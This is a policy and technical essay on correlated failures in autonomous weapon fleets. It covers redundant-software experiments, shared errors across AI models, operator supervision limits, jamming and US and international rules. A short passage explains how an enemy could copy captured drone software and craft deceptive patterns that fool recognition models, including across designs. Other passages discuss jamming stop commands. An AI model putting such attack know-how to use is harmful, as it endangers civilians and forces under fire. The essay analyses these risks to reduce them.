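People also have to collect the records. In 1991 American commanders decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned of the timing error only because Israeli commanders used them. Voluntary reports also miss many incidents. In a survey of 149 Australian firefighting pilots, 91 said they had had an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 said they had reported it, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap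 in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026).

The number of operations on record matters more than the number of weapons for estimating the risk of a mass failure. By the rule of three, an army needs about 3,000 operations without a mass failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000 per operation, whether each operation involves ten drones or 10,000. Those operations must also include the conditions that could trigger a shared fault. For example, 3,000 F-22 missions over Nevada would not have exposed the software fault that occurred when the jets crossed the International Date Line.

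## Do different designs fail independently?

An army could guard against a fault that affects its whole fleet by using different software designs. It could buy drones from four companies instead of one, or have each drone run two different recognition programs before it attacks. Both measures work only if different designs make different mistakes. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, though usually far less often than identical copies.

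### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and accept the majority answer. This is called N-version programming. As with a reactor's spare pumps, the redundancy works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of whether different designs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a simple missile-defence program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before running on a million more. It failed a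 case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 cases expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

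In the published counts, one program failed on average in about 700 of the million cases, and two programs picked at random failed together in about 13. A system that failed only when both programs did would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single program, compared with about 1,900 times less often if the programs had failed independently. The correlation between failures was only about 0.02, compared with 1 for two copies of a program that receive the same input. Even a correlation this low can make joint failures dozens of times more common than they would be under independence.

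About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them.

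The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that independence did not hold for this one program.

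### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs might fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x), the difficulty of an input x, be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². For an input picked at random, one program fails with probability E(θ), the average difficulty, and two both fail with probability E(θ²), the average of the squared difficulty. The two are related by

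E(θ²) = [E(θ)]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected if the designs fail independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of the vehicles a drone inspects are easy to identify, and no recognition program mistakes them for targets. Each of the other 1% is hard to identify, perhaps because trees hide half of it, and one program in ten mistakes it for a target.

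| | Share of vehicles | Chance that one program errs | Chance that two both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Two programs therefore err together on one vehicle in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their errors were independent across all vehicles. Their errors are independent for any particular vehicle. But when a vehicle's difficulty is unknown, an error by one program shows that the vehicle is hard, which raises the chance that the other program errs too from 0.1% to 10%.

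Different designs could plausibly fail together at target recognition, because some images contain less information than others. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) lists hidden objects, small objects and low resolution among the common causes of error in image recognition. Another company's software would have to work from the same poor image.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a system would need. In one of their hypothetical examples, each version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the majority vote must fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others. Voting can even increase the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs err on an input, a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority.

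### Deliberately different methods

If hard inputs cause joint failures, engineers could look for methods that find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. With methods A and B, the chance that both fail is

E(θ_A θ_B) = E(θ_A) E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

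For example, suppose a camera system errs only in fog, on a tenth of the vehicles it meets there, and a radar system errs only on vehicles parked beside metal buildings, on a tenth of them. If 1% of vehicles are in fog and a different 1% are parked beside metal buildings, each system errs on 0.1% of all vehicles, but the two never err on the same vehicle.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, meaning that the situations hard for one design tend to be easy for the other. They also note that if one method is much worse than another, two versions built with the better method may fail together less often than one version built with each. A camera-guided weapon and a radar-guided one could both mistake a bus for a missile launcher of the same size, and both would attack the wrong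 building if given the wrong coordinates.

Aircraft makers disagree about whether the extra effort is worthwhile. Airbus put deliberately different software in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777, according to Littlewood and colleagues, because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Software written to a mistaken requirement would be wrong even if each version were written differently.

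### The experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages. They kept the original specification and the requirement that each program pass 200 acceptance tests, and they used a million random cases. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

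More than half of these programs, 27 of the 48, never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, a smaller excess than the tenfold one among the students, but the programs that did fail were very similar. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of failing programs, both failed on exactly the same cases, which is possible only if 16 of the 21 failing programs had identical records.

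Most of the problems came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems. Pairs of programs from the same agent system had identical records in 65% of cases, compared with 55% for pairs from different systems, so changing the agent system made little difference.

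Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting was most useful as protection against choosing an unusually bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

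### Do learned models make the same errors?

Target-recognition software learns from examples, so its errors may not resemble programmers' mistakes. Recent studies of the errors that learned models share are mostly about language models, which answer questions in text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

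*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites another study, by Goel and colleagues, that also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. One likely reason is that better models no longer make scattered mistakes on easy questions, so most of their remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for every model. Models can still err together less often as they improve. If two models each err on 10% of questions and share 30% of those errors, they err together on 3% of questions. If their successors each err on 1% and share 60% of those errors, they err together on 0.6%.

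Newer results also suggest that adding more language models gives limited protection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing the second model from a different family barely reduced shared errors.

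There is less evidence from images, but it is somewhat more encouraging. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text by asking them to mark the position of objects. The table shows how often a second attempt marked the same wrong point as the first.

| First model | Same model tries again | A different model tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |
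| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |

Using a different model roughly halved the repeated errors for two of the three, but between 29% and 48% remained. If the models erred independently and each had an error rate of a few per cent, the second would repeat only a few per cent of the first one's errors.

Whether two systems make the same errors may depend more on the type of model each uses than on which company made it. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on 2,000 small pictures. Similar kinds shared many errors, but networks designed specifically for images shared few with the other kinds. The test was small and the models were deliberately not tuned for accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about military software.

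None of these studies tested target recognition in weapons. Language models learn from much of the same public text, whereas two armies or companies could collect separate images of tanks. But suppliers who start from the same public vision model and adapt it to military targets could inherit the same weaknesses.

### Deceptive images that fool several models

An enemy can also make an easy image hard. Someone who captures a drone and copies its software can alter a pattern bit by bit until the software misclassifies any vehicle carrying the pattern as a target, or misses a real target. Ghanem lists deceptive inputs that work on more than one model as a danger of common ancestry, such as a shared base model or model family.

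Mixing designs protects a fleet less if a pattern that fools one design's recognition software often fools the others too. Suppose an army has four designs in equal numbers, and the enemy develops a pattern that fools one of them. If the pattern works on no other design, a quarter of the fleet is vulnerable. If it has a 50% chance of working on each of the others, about 63% of the fleet is vulnerable on average. There seems to be no public figure for how often a pattern that fools one military system also fools another, and a rate measured on public models may be wrong for software trained on secret images.

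Mixing designs also gives the enemy more software to exploit. An enemy who wants to cause one wrongful attack, perhaps to discredit the army using the weapons, needs to fool only the weakest of the four designs.

### Several checks on one weapon

An army can use different designs as several checks on one weapon or as several kinds of weapon in one fleet. If a weapon attacks only when every check approves, all the checks must fail for it to make a wrongful attack. But in a mixed fleet, each drone depends on its own software, so a single failure is enough to do harm.

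The benefit of giving a weapon several checks depends almost entirely on how many errors the checks share. Dung and Mai (2025) describe the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper on making AI systems safe. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

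The earlier example of easy and hard vehicles lies between those extremes. Each check has an error rate of 0.1% per vehicle.

| Checks that must all fail | If independent | If all find the same 1% of vehicles hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Each extra check makes a wrongful attack ten times rarer rather than a thousand times rarer, which is still a large improvement. But if every check misidentifies the same one in 100,000 vehicles, adding more checks cannot bring the error rate below one in 100,000.

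Checking again with the same design can also catch errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, asking the same model again with a zoomed-in image caught 40% to 50% of the errors left after a first check, while asking a different model caught 68% to 78%. In an older example from Littlewood and colleagues, Tandem computers survived 82% of software failures by running two copies of the same software slightly out of step. A drone could similarly look at a vehicle from two angles before attacking.

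Checks that work in different ways should share fewer errors. A rule that forbids attacks outside a fixed area doesn't depend on the camera, so it can stop a drone that mistakes a bus ten kilometres beyond the front for a launcher, but it would not protect a bus inside the area. People are another possible check. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and models on distorted images and found that the agreement between their errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But Ghanem warns that people who see the machine's output before forming their own judgement are no longer independent of it, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem.

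Extra checks also reject more real targets. If three independent checks each reject 10% of real targets, a drone that needs all three to approve will reject 27%.

### Four designs in one fleet

Suppose an army replaces its 10,000 identical drones with four designs, 2,500 drones of each. Every drone still has an error rate of 0.001, and a tenth of that comes from causes that make every drone of its design fail. Each design therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having all its drones fail in any one operation.

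The table compares the single-design fleet with two mixed fleets. In the first mixed fleet, the designs share no causes of failure. In the second, a tenth of the causes that disable one design also disable the other three, for example because all the drones use the same map.

| Per operation | One design | Four designs, nothing shared | Four designs, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
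| Chance that at least 2,500 fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Chance that at least 5,000 fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |

Splitting the fleet among four designs makes it much rarer for half the fleet to fail, but about four times as common for a quarter to fail, because any of the four designs can fail. An army that could survive 2,500 wrongful attacks but not 10,000 should prefer the mixed fleet. If 2,500 would be enough to start a wider war, the single design is safer.

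Using different designs loses most of its benefit if they share even a small fraction of their causes of failure. If they share none, the chance of losing at least half the fleet falls by a factor of about 1,700. If a tenth of the causes affect every design, it falls by a factor of ten, and if half do, it only halves. Buying from four companies therefore achieves little if all four use the same recognition program, satellite network or update server.

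The costs are easier to predict than the benefits:

- **Testing.** If the army can afford 300,000 trials, each design gets 75,000. With no errors, the 95% upper bound for a single design rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25,000. The bound on the average error rate of the whole fleet stays at 1 in 100,000, but one design could be much worse than the others without the army knowing.
- **Learning from failures.** Each design gains experience only a quarter as fast. Under Duane's formula with b = 0.5, the improving fleet that would make about six errors over 39,000 uses makes about 12 if engineers can't apply lessons from one design to another.
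- **Quality.** The second-best design is usually worse than the best. If the best has an error rate of 0.1% and the other three 0.2%, the average rises to 0.175%, and the expected number of failures per operation from 10 to 17.5.
- **Interactions.** Four designs form six pairs of different designs, and the army has to test whether each pair can share the same airspace safely.

Two designs may be a better compromise than four, especially for a small army. They prevent a fault in one design from disabling the whole fleet, and each still gets half the testing and experience. Different sensors or recognition methods are probably more useful than extra suppliers of the same kind of software.

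### Measuring the overlap before buying

An army can measure how many recognition errors two designs share by running both on the same recorded encounters. Suppose it has 300,000 recordings with known answers, and each design errs on about 300 of them. If their errors were independent, the designs would probably share none. If their errors were concentrated in the same 1% of vehicles, as in the earlier example, they would share about 30. The army could easily tell these cases apart and choose the pair with the fewest shared errors instead of the two designs with the best individual scores.

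The method is much less useful for very reliable designs. With an error rate of one in 100,000, each design would err on about three recordings, too few to estimate how much the designs' errors overlap. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Recordings also reveal only recognition errors, so they would not reveal failures caused by a shared map, clock or satellite link.

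## How quickly can a failing fleet be stopped?

If a shared fault sends 300 drones after the wrong targets, the harm depends on how long they keep attacking. An army that can't reduce the error rate or the failure correlation may still be able to limit the harm by stopping the drones sooner.

### Damage before correction

Damage before correction is the number of wrongful attacks a failing fleet makes before people stop it or it runs out of ammunition. Until the ammunition runs out, it is

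failing weapons × attacks per hour × time to correction

It can never exceed the number of attacks for which the failing weapons carry ammunition. This is a simple version of Scharre's damage potential.

Suppose a fault makes every attack by a fleet of 300 reusable drones wrongful, and each drone attacks twice an hour. The fleet then makes 600 wrongful attacks an hour, or ten a minute. It makes 300 wrongful attacks if people need 30 minutes to stop it, and 50 if they need five. The table also accounts for the ammunition limit and assumes a steady pace of attack.

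| Time to correction | 300 reusable drones with four missiles each | 300 single-use drones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 300 |
| 2 hours | 1,200 | 300 |
| 10 hours | 1,200 | 300 |

Stopping the single-use drones after 30 minutes achieves nothing, because they have all exploded by then. But crews who don't know about the fault may keep launching more. If they launch 200 an hour, the total can rise by 200 for every hour that nobody notices the fault.

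To stop a failing fleet, its operators have to notice the errors, realise that they have a common cause, decide to halt the fleet and get the order to the weapons. A faster radio link shortens only the last step.

### One seeker on three weapons

Scharre compares three anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker, the part that finds and recognises a target. The HARM is an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator must fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, the single-use drone described earlier, searches a wide area for much longer. The third is a hypothetical armed drone that could search for 8 to 24 hours, attack several radars and return to base.

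Suppose each weapon has the same fault, a seeker that mistakes certain civilian radars for enemy ones, and comes across such a radar once every ten hours of searching on average. The table shows the expected result for 300 of each weapon if nobody intervenes and they find no real targets.

| Weapon | Search time | Most targets it can hit | Wrongful attacks by 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1 | about 2 |
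| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 1 | about 66 |
| Armed drone | 24 hours | 4 | about 680 |

The HARM figure is probably too high. The missile's seeker covers a small area for a short time, and firing 300 missiles takes 300 human decisions, so pilots could stop firing once they learned of the first mistake.

Armed drones with four missiles each can do less damage than Harpies with one warhead each if only the drones can be stopped. If controllers could halt the drones after one hour, the drones would make only about 30 wrongful attacks. The Harpies would make about 66 if nobody could recall them after launch, which Scharre thinks is possible. Scharre considers the armed drone the more dangerous weapon, and that is right if nobody can stop either of them.

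Scharre also describes a version of the drone that sends each target to a person for approval. If its seeker made the same mistake, the person might approve one wrong target but could then reject the rest.

Stopping a fleet quickly doesn't help when the first attack does most of the harm. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to attack, so nobody sends one on patrol. But an army could send armed drones to patrol a border during a crisis, and one of them might start a war even if the army stopped the fleet a minute later.

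### How many weapons can one person watch?

People can approve each attack a weapon makes, watch the weapon and step in if something goes wrong, or let it operate without supervision. In 2016 Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that could fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. Incoming rockets and missiles can arrive too fast or in numbers too large for a person to approve each shot.

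The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits, and an operator confirms each target before the system fires. Scharre likens such an operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, because one mistake can't lead to another without a further human decision.

Supervision often limits a failure without preventing it. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted their automation too much to prevent the first wrongful attack, the shootdown of a Tornado jet, but Scharre credits them with quickly regaining control and halting the system. The confusion that led to the shootdown could easily have happened again, and Scharre argues that without anyone to stop them, the batteries might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

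Even one weapon can require a person's full attention. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E guided a weapon towards a suspected Serbian radar using a camera in its nose. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church. The crew took nine seconds to recognise the mistake and steer the weapon towards an empty field, which left three seconds before impact. A person watching 300 drones that each attack twice an hour would have an average of six seconds per attack.

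Experiments suggest that the number of machines one person can supervise depends on the task. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. They did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, and their performance tended to drop once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a commander directed about 100 robots in a field exercise and completed the missions, though the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

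The commander could handle more machines partly because they could direct a whole group of robots with one order, whereas each missile needed its own decision. Recognising a wrong target is more like the missile task, since a person has to look at each target separately. Neither experiment measured how quickly people notice that a weapon has chosen the wrong target.

If an operator has to approve every attack, each check takes ten seconds, and the operator is busy 70% of the time, one person can make roughly 252 checks an hour. That is enough for 126 drones that each attack twice an hour. But attacks rarely come at an even pace. If all 126 drones found targets at once, the last would wait 21 minutes for an answer, and a moving target would probably have gone by then. Commanders would be tempted to let the drones attack without waiting for approval.

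### When the enemy jams the link

Supervision from a distance needs a working radio link, so designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options:

- A **fail-safe** weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself.
- A **fail-dangerous** weapon follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
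- A **fail-deadly** weapon may choose and attack new targets by itself.

With fail-deadly weapons, jamming removes the benefit of supervision. The 300 reusable drones would make 50 wrongful attacks if people could stop them in five minutes, but 1,200 if the enemy jammed the stop command until the drones ran out of missiles. An enemy who had found a way to make the drones attack their own side would also have a strong reason to jam the link.

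A fail-safe weapon avoids this problem, but the enemy can prevent new attacks just by jamming it. Ukraine's homing drones already work much like fail-safe weapons. An army that wants them to find new targets behind a jammed front line has to give up this protection.

Scharre suggests putting the controllers in nearby vehicles, since jam-resistant links work best over short distances. This seems practical for a few expensive aircraft. It is harder for thousands of cheap drones, because both the links and the controllers' attention are limited.

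The stop command can also fail for the same reason as the weapons. A hacker who makes a fleet attack the wrong targets may also be able to block the order to stop it. This is less of a risk on ships and at bases, where crews usually control their defensive weapons through cables and can disable them by hand. An army could cut the radio link to keep hackers out, but Scharre thinks this would usually be a mistake, because malware can still get in during maintenance and nobody can regain control without a link.

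### Limiting the damage in advance

Several measures limit the damage even when nobody notices the failure in time.

| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer weapons active at once | Failing weapons | Less firepower at any one time |
| A smaller permitted area | Attacks per hour, if it excludes places with many wrong targets | Real targets outside the area escape |
| Fewer attacks per weapon | Ammunition limit | More weapons needed for the same task |
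| Expiry timer | Time to correction | Weapons may expire before finding a target |
| Staged software release | Failing weapons | Repairs also arrive more slowly |
| Suspending the whole type | Time to correction | The army loses the entire force for a time |

If an army halves the number of active drones, the attacks each makes per hour and the time to correction, the three reductions multiply, so damage before correction falls to about an eighth, from 300 wrongful attacks to about 38. These reductions don't make the weapons more accurate. An army that sends 150 drones in the morning and 150 in the afternoon should still expect as many ordinary errors as one that sends all 300 together, but a fault that people discover at noon can affect only half of the drones.

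**Expiry timers** are especially useful for drones without a radio link. In the example, if the 300 drones shut down after 20 minutes, they can make at most 200 wrongful attacks, even if nobody notices a problem. The timer should have its own clock and power supply so that a fault in the drone's main computer doesn't disable it too. It also needs thorough testing. If timers failed as often as the M85's self-destruct mechanism did in the Norwegian trial, about 77 of the 300 drones would keep flying.

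**Staged releases** work well against obvious faults. Suppose an army installs new software on 100 single-use drones before giving it to the other 9,900. A fault that causes an error once in 20 uses has a 99% chance of appearing among the first 100. A fault that causes an error once in 1,000 uses has only a 10% chance, and one triggered by a future date won't appear before then. Staging can also delay an urgent repair. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late in 1991, and a cautious release could have delayed it further.

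Suspending a whole type of weapon after one failure works only if the weapons are very reliable. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 attacks a day, one attack in 1,000 goes wrong, and each error leads to a two-day suspension. The fleet would fight for one day on average between suspensions, so it would be grounded two thirds of the time. If only one attack in 100,000 went wrong, it would be grounded about 2% of the time.

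A better rule for the less reliable fleet would be to suspend it after three errors in the same hour. If failures are independent, chance alone would trigger a suspension only about once in ten years. If a shared fault caused 600 wrongful attacks an hour, the third would come within 18 seconds. But the rule depends on somebody noticing the errors. If the army notices only one wrongful attack in 100, the third report will come after about 300 wrongful attacks, or half an hour.

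An enemy could also fake or provoke errors to get the fleet grounded. A commander who depends on a single type of drone might then refuse to ground it, even for a real fault. Grounding one type would be easier in a mixed fleet, because the other types could keep fighting.

### The military case for large numbers

Armies want large fleets because cheap drones can overwhelm a smaller number of expensive defences. If three quarters of the drones never arrive, an army has to launch 400 to get 100 through. With a limit of 100 in the air at once, only about 25 would arrive at a time, and the defenders could deal with each group separately.

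The Pentagon is pursuing this advantage. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November 2026 describes the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The command is due to start operating by October 2027. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415.

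Large attacks also push defenders towards autonomy, because people can't approve every shot when hundreds of drones arrive together. Each side's large fleet then gives the other a reason to reduce human control.

This argument is strongest against limits on how many weapons may be active at once, and much weaker against timers, staged updates and fixed areas, which still allow an army to attack in large numbers. Scharre also questions how much armies need full autonomy for offense, and considers its value against people "questionable, at best", since people on foot move slowly enough for someone to approve each attack.

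### What American rules require

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires these weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match their commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must stop or ask its operator for instructions. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching it off. These rules can reduce attacks per hour and time to correction, but the directive sets no figure for either.

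The directive doesn't limit how many weapons may run the same software or require an estimate of how many could fail together. Its aim of minimising the "consequences of failures" could cover a mass failure, but officials would have to infer that. FAS's *weapons autonomy* quotes the original 2012 directive's list of causes of failure, which includes jamming and enemy interference in the supply chain. Either could affect many weapons at once, but the directive lists them only as reasons a system might fail.

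The update ordered in the June 2026 presidential memorandum was due by 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS.

Congress may add its own requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how weapons select targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would similarly require a way to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

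The Senate committee's draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help analysts find shared faults and estimate how often weapons fail together if it also included the number of weapons in use. None of the requirements Liang lists directly addresses fleet size or common-cause failure. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. In the summer, Liang considered the draft's passage through Congress uncertain, and the House version was less specific.

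### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts of a negotiating text included similar limits.

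The closest term to fleet size in these texts is "scale." Limiting the scale of one operation could reduce the number of weapons that fail together, but an army could still run the same software in a hundred operations at once. The 2023 list doesn't mention shared software or common-cause failure.

The convention's review conference of 16–20 November 2026 could have started negotiations on a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

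The expert group will keep drafting the text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because the group works by consensus, one country can block a limit on fleet size, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate". Meanwhile, each army can decide for itself how many weapons may share software and how quickly it must be able to stop them.
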